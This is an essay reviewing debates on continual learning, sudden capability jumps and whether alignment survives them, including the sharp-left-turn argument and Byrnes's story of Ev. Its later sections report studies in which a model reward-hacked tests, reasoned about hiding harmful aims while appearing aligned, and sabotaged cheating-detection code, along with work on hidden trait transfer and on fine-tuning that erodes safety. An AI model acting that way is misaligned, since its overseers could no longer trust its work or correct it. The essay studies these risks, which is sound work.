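Byrnes had renewed his 2023 objection to that approach in March 2026, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He accepts that longer context windows and better notes help a model keep track of information, but he thinks they can't give it new ways of understanding the world. He argues that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert.

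Byrnes proposes an experiment that he says nobody has run. Developers would train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it tricky questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices and how to multiply them. The model processes text through a fixed number of layers for each word it writes, and he doubts that this leaves enough steps to build one unfamiliar concept on another. The model could write notes to itself, but it would have to interpret them with the same unchanged weights.

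One commenter replied that a model could explain a new concept to itself so clearly that its early layers would represent the concept at once, and later layers could then build on it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, could teach the model to write such explanations. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but added that AI might automate much of AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because pretraining already supplies most of the concepts. The second point is stronger, because a model could greatly speed up research while still lacking the ability Byrnes describes.

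The title of Byrnes's post refers to a related claim. Suppose a language-model-style network watches a game-playing program improve from random moves to skilled play over a million steps. Developers then freeze the network's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects it to imitate skilled play but not to go on improving for another ten million moves, as the original program might. To keep improving, it would have to simulate millions of changes to another system's weights without changing its own. Another commenter argued that a network can carry out at most about as many steps of such learning in a single pass as it has layers, so the limit comes from its design, whether or not it learned by imitation.

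Byrnes doesn't think changing a model's weights is enough for real continual learning, which in his sense can keep building new concepts on earlier ones, starting from nothing. A commenter cited work from Sakana, an AI company, on a network that reads a document and instantly produces a small set of extra weights for a language model. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as real continual learning. He also doubted that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When someone cited a new mathematics system as counterevidence, he declined to argue, saying "Time will tell!" He did note that the system used Lean to check which proofs were valid, while people had made progress long before proof checkers existed.

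He was similarly unimpressed by models that finish long programming tasks. In his view, a person who had read two billion lines of code, a century of reading day and night, could program for eight hours without learning anything new. The same reasoning would apply to many of OpenAI's research tasks. This argument makes his position harder to test, since he can attribute almost any success to what the model already knew. The linear algebra experiment would avoid that problem, because the developers would know what they had left out.

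Someone else suggested looking at a whole line of models. ChatGPT, considered as one product over several years, has learned from complaints and failures, even though each version has fixed weights. This is slow continual learning, and it raises the problem of selection again, because developers use their own discernment to decide what each new model should learn from.

### How sudden the jump would be

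In June 2025 Byrnes described the kind of AI he expects to keep learning without an outside check on its ideas. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects that to come from brain-like AGI, a future general AI that learns by methods similar to the brain's. He cites the human cortex, a sheet of about 100 million similar units, as evidence that a far better learning method exists. The design of the whole brain fits in a fairly small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets.

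Byrnes guesses that developers could train such an AI from scratch with a thousandth of the computing power they used for language models in 2022. It could think at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card. Once the method does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 more person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. He doesn't rule out a single training run passing both milestones in the same week. In January he had thought a more gradual transition was more likely. That view is compatible with his June account, which allows for a much more abrupt jump.

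Byrnes thinks language models become useful early because they copy what people have written, and that this limits how far they can go beyond it. In his view, a brain-like AGI would have to work most things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. It would look unimpressive for a long time, and its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems before it could compete with language models.

One commenter disputed Byrnes's guess that human-level thought could run on a gaming graphics card. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and at one byte each they would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than such a card can hold. For Byrnes to be right, most of the brain's storage must be unnecessary for human-level thought. Another commenter estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which cost around $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000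 in 2030. Even if Byrnes is far too optimistic about the hardware, many groups could afford experiments on that scale.

He also considered why nobody had already found the method, and compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians despite a $1 million prize and might still turn out to have an elegant proof. Seventeen months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof, but it is 17 million lines long, and whether a short one exists is still unknown. The example also helps Byrnes less now because Claude's part in the proof makes it more plausible that language models will play a large role in the search for a new kind of AI. He expected them to be no more than a research tool, comparable to Google or a programming library. He had said, though, that a larger role wouldn't much change his concern, which is about what happens after the discovery.

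Byrnes challenges people who expect a gradual rise to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of one. One candidate, based on Pope's 2023 argument, is that in most fields an AI would have to wait for experiments to show which of its ideas were right. Byrnes could answer that people face the same limit, and that an AI with better discernment would waste fewer experiments. That would make it much faster than people in mathematics and software, where checks are quick, but its advantage would be smaller in medicine, where a trial can take years. His two-year estimate is therefore more convincing for how soon an AI could learn a field's existing knowledge than for how soon it could add to it.

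## Whether alignment would survive the growth in ability

A jump in ability becomes a sharp left turn only if alignment fails to keep up. Soares gave humans as an example of such a failure, because natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and those descendants invented contraception. Pope thinks we can learn as little about AI alignment from this example as we can about AI ability from the surge in human ability.

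### Genetic fitness and separate training runs

The example seems to illustrate distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system learned and those it meets later. The ancestral environment would be the training, and the modern world would be a test that people are failing. Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that nobody alive today trained in the ancestral environment. A brain learns throughout its life, from rewards and from its own wrong predictions. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker are therefore separate training runs of much the same design on different data. The difference in what they want is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that a system with good values in one setting will lose them in another.

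In a reply under the post, Pope added that probably nothing in the brain directly rewards genetic fitness. Descendants arrive too long after the acts that led to them for their number to be a useful learning signal, so the brain rewards precursors such as sex instead. Pope had argued earlier that no ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so none could value it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. He thinks human values are an easier target for AI developers, because people acquired those values through reward learning.

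One commenter drew the gloomier lesson that perhaps brains reward precursors of fitness because fitness itself was too hard a target, and AI developers will also have to settle for something easier than what they want. The commenter added that evolution had millions of attempts, and a failed one was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

Pope prefers to compare AI with the way one person acquires values. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't rid the world of them if given enormous power. Most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them endless bliss but killed a relative. So people don't simply pursue reward, but their values are closely related to what they found rewarding growing up. Pope thinks those values would fairly reliably survive a large gain in ability. The dog lover is only a thought experiment, though, and Pope grants that many people would harm themselves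 through reckless self-modification.

Pope's distinction between training runs works well for a model whose weights stay fixed after release, but less well for the AI that worries Byrnes, which would keep learning as its surroundings changed. Its training would never end, so its developers would have to ask what the same built-in rewards would produce in a world they hadn't foreseen, and the human case is relevant to that question.

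### Eight techniques and eleven advances

Pope would rather rely on evidence from AI itself. He lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to fit written principles. He also lists eleven recent advances in capability, including a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training text, arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and retrieval, which lets a model look up passages in a database.

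He doesn't expect any of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the alignment techniques. Adding retrieval might make the settings that developers had found for human feedback work less well, but he thinks ordinary engineering could fix that. The people who made the advances weren't trying to keep alignment techniques working. His main exception is interpretability research that depends on the details of a network's internal structure, because that research may have to change when the network's design does.

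The two lists make 88 pairs, so this is a bold prediction. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of causing serious trouble, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did. But a single bad pair might not be a disaster if developers noticed it, since they could drop the advance or change the technique.

A commenter objected that Pope had listed better ways of building models, while people who fear a sharp left turn are thinking of new things a model can do, such as translating between English and French. The commenter agreed that no new ability had yet made an alignment technique fail, but thought future abilities might be much larger and arrive together. Pope answered that the list was about AIs doing AI research, not about the sharp left turn. That is a fair reply, but it means the list offers little reassurance about a sudden jump with some other cause.

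Someone else asked for an example of a system that acquired its values early and kept them as it grew more capable, without further correction. Pope's list contains no such example, because his techniques mostly correct a model's behaviour as problems appear. Those corrections would stop working if a model learned to hide its problems.

Pope is more cautious about AIs that refine their own training data. He reasons that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He also argues that few subsets of internet text can be ruinous, since models already learn from an enormous variety of it and alignment techniques would otherwise be failing. He admits that the longer-term effects of training models on other models' outputs are harder to predict.

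Later experiments justified that caution. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, though the sequences contained no references to owls. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising the AI researcher Owain Evans's work on such effects, notes that removing a misaligned model's visibly bad outputs may not be enough to prevent misalignment in a model trained on the rest. The trait may also stay hidden until something triggers it, or appear in one such model but not another.

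### Knowing what to want

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, went further than Pope in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). He argued that it is easier to know what you want than how to get it. Almost anyone can recognise that a cure for cancer would be good, but finding one is extremely hard. People also write about their values constantly, so a model learns about them in detail from ordinary text. By the time it could transform the world, it should long since have learned what people would want from that transformation.

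This is a good argument that capable AIs will understand human values, but a weaker one that they will act on them, because a con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly well and still cheat them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* develops this objection, arguing that the preference for simple solutions in neural network training helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behaviour do so. On this view, the main obstacle isn't that an AI will be confused about what its supervisors want it to want.

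In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had explained the difference by arguing that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will sooner or later have a bridge fall down, but one who wants the wrong bridge can build it perfectly. Training can correct a goal only when the goal leads to behaviour that earns a worse score, and the scores themselves contain mistakes.

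Pope had asked why anyone should take seriously the claim that AIs will suddenly become more general just as alignment techniques fail. A commenter replied that the two naturally go together. Whether an AI is aligned depends on what it will do given its beliefs and the actions open to it. A sudden gain in generality changes its beliefs and gives it many more possible actions, so it may no longer be aligned. Its good behaviour before the change becomes weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards, though the change doesn't imply that it will behave badly.

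### The story of Ev

Byrnes turned this concern into a story in a 2023 comment. A critic had objected that natural selection sets up the learning process rather than producing minds directly. People like ice cream because they ate some and found it rewarding, which seems much less alarming. Byrnes agreed that evolution wasn't a helpful comparison here and replaced it with an intelligent designer called Ev.

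Ev lives on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to design humans who will pass on their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives. Injury hurts, so they avoid it, and sweet food is rewarding, especially when they are hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts the design, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

When Ev returns, people refuse to walk under ladders and have strong opinions about Jupiter's position. They take Ozempic and Adderall because they dislike the hunger and attention she gave them. They satisfy their drive to explore by playing video games indoors. Byrnes says Ev could explain much of this in hindsight but would have struggled to predict it, even though she designed all their drives.

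| In the story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev | The programmers |
| Learning within a human lifetime | Training the AI |
| Adult humans | The finished AGIs |
| Ev leaves people alone for 100,000 years | AGIs act on their own and invent technology without detailed human approval |
| People want things Ev didn't foresee | AGIs want things the programmers didn't foresee |

The story avoids Pope's main complaints about evolution, because Ev plans ahead and the learning happens within a lifetime, which is the comparison Pope recommends. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes used the story to explain why ability might outgrow alignment. He connected it to the three ingredients of open-ended progress, which are producing, selecting and building on ideas. As people keep doing these things, they keep changing how they see the world and what they can do in it. Each change is a new distribution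 shift, and Ev tested her design only against the first few.

Jacob Cannell thinks Ev should be delighted. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he takes the worry to be that an inner optimizer will take over and pursue its own ends. He argues that this didn't happen to humans, who number more than eight billion, while there are fewer than a million other great apes. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, raised a similar doubt in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024).

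The large human population does count against the idea that unforeseen desires quickly lead to disaster, and most of Ev's surprises are fairly harmless. But Byrnes claims that Ev couldn't have predicted what people would come to want, and a large population doesn't refute that. The large population may not last, either, since birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many countries, and people might leave their genes behind altogether if they ever moved their minds into computers. Someone who releases a powerful AI needs to know more than that its first few surprises were tolerable.

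A different objection is that AI developers won't walk away for 100,000 years, so they can test a system and correct it. Byrnes replied to a critic that the essay had already considered how programmers might do better than Ev, and he thought the critic had missed his main concern. Optimists say that an AI with a robust wish to be helpful or obedient will apply that wish in new situations. Byrnes asks whether the wish would be robust enough if the AI kept revising its ideas and discovering new options.

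### Three grounds for optimism

Byrnes considers three ways this could still turn out well. In the first, people keep up with the AI's new ideas, perhaps because they help produce them. If a new technology gives the AI an option nobody had considered, people notice and adjust its training. Ev could have done the same if she had been there when someone invented ice cream. Byrnes doubts this will last, because an AI that has to wait for people is slower than one that doesn't, and someone will eventually build the faster one.

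The second possibility is that an AI runs on its own but stays obedient or helpful. Millidge's argument matters most here. An AI that sincerely wanted to help could use its growing knowledge to work out what helping means in an unfamiliar situation, or it could ask. Byrnes thinks this assumes the AI's motivation is already sound. An AI that had learned a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness might apply it just as diligently, and the error could matter more as the AI gained more options. Early mistakes might be easy to correct, but only if the AI still wanted people to correct them.

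Programmers might also design better drives than Ev's, because they know about her mistakes and can inspect a network's internal workings far more easily than anyone can inspect a brain. Qureshi notes that researchers can monitor and adjust the internal representations of traits such as sycophancy. Byrnes accepts that programmers can hope to do better, but nobody yet knows how to write drives that would reliably produce a kind and trustworthy AGI. His own research partly aims to find out. He guesses that describing the innate drives behind human compassion would take hundreds of lines of simplified code, and says nobody knows what those lines are.

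Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work. The first seems to deserve the most credit, because nobody has to get an AI's motives right on the first try. But people would have to accept slower progress for as long as the danger lasts. Whether they would depends partly on politics and business, so we can't settle it from the Ev story or Pope's list of techniques.

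### AI that keeps learning

Byrnes had already argued in December 2023 that much of Pope's optimism depends on what kind of AI people build. In "AI is easy to control", Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, had put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that many of their claims apply only to AI trained much like the language models of the time. He found many of their arguments plausible if future AI stayed that way, but he also found some pessimistic arguments plausible and wasn't sure what to think.

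Byrnes thought three of Pope and Belrose's arguments did not fit brain-like AGI. One was that developers fully control what an AI sees. Byrnes answered that a person staring into space in bed can work out something important about string theory, so controlling an AI's inputs may not control its conclusions. Another was that gradient descent would dismantle a secret plan to kill people, because those parts of the network could do something more useful. Byrnes replied that people can hold a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He suspects that brain-like AGI would revise its desires by a cruder method than gradient descent.

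The last argument concerned testing. Developers can reset a language model after each experiment and repeat it. An AI that keeps learning changes slightly when it reads something new, so earlier results may no longer apply. Developers could still save a copy and test it as often as they liked, which preserves more of the advantage than Byrnes suggests. But they would be testing the AI as it was when they saved it, and would need to repeat the tests as it learned.

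Byrnes wanted Pope and Belrose to state that their essay wouldn't apply if the most powerful AI turned out to be very different. They could still argue that such an AI would be controllable, but they would have to make that case separately. He also thought AI could escape human control even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people will build AIs that badly want to win a war or make money, some will think it unethical to make AIs that only obey, and some will just want to see what happens.

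### Evidence from language models

Experiments on current AIs can show how well alignment holds up when developers train models to do more. But because current AIs mostly don't update their weights as they work, such experiments can't settle what would happen to Byrnes's continual learner.

The most worrying result came from Anthropic in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early so that it appears to pass. They then rewarded the model for passing tests on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew it could cheat on. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to do much worse on tests of misalignment unrelated to cheating at code.

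When the researchers asked the model about its goals, half its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding harmful aims. When they asked it to help write software to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary training from human feedback made it behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but it remained misaligned on programming tasks where it acted more independently.

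Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The last reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Apparently the model had been learning from its cheating that it was the kind of system that breaks rules, and it stopped learning this once cheating was allowed.

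This counts against Pope's expectation that training mainly affects similar behaviour in similar situations. It also gives Byrnes a small example of alignment that holds where developers trained for it and fails elsewhere. But the researchers deliberately taught the model how to cheat. They also found the damage and repaired much of it by changing the model's instructions, which looks a lot like the ordinary engineering Pope had in mind.

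Pope also proposed testing his prediction directly by combining a randomly chosen alignment technique with a randomly chosen capability advance and measuring whether the technique still works. Researchers have studied similar combinations. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong and colleagues (2024) stored models' weights as less precise numbers, which makes the models cheaper to run. Models with 4-bit weights were about as trustworthy as the originals, but models with 3-bit weights were markedly less so. Pope's list includes the much milder 8-bit version, so the result supports his prediction.

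Qi and colleagues (2023) reported a less favourable result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on Alpaca, a harmless collection of instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose from about 5% to more than 30%. A language model had written most of Alpaca's data, and Pope lists generating data this way as an alignment technique. Mixing safety examples into the data reduced the harm but did not remove it. Pope thought engineers could manage this kind of interference between new training and existing safeguards, but they have to look for it first.
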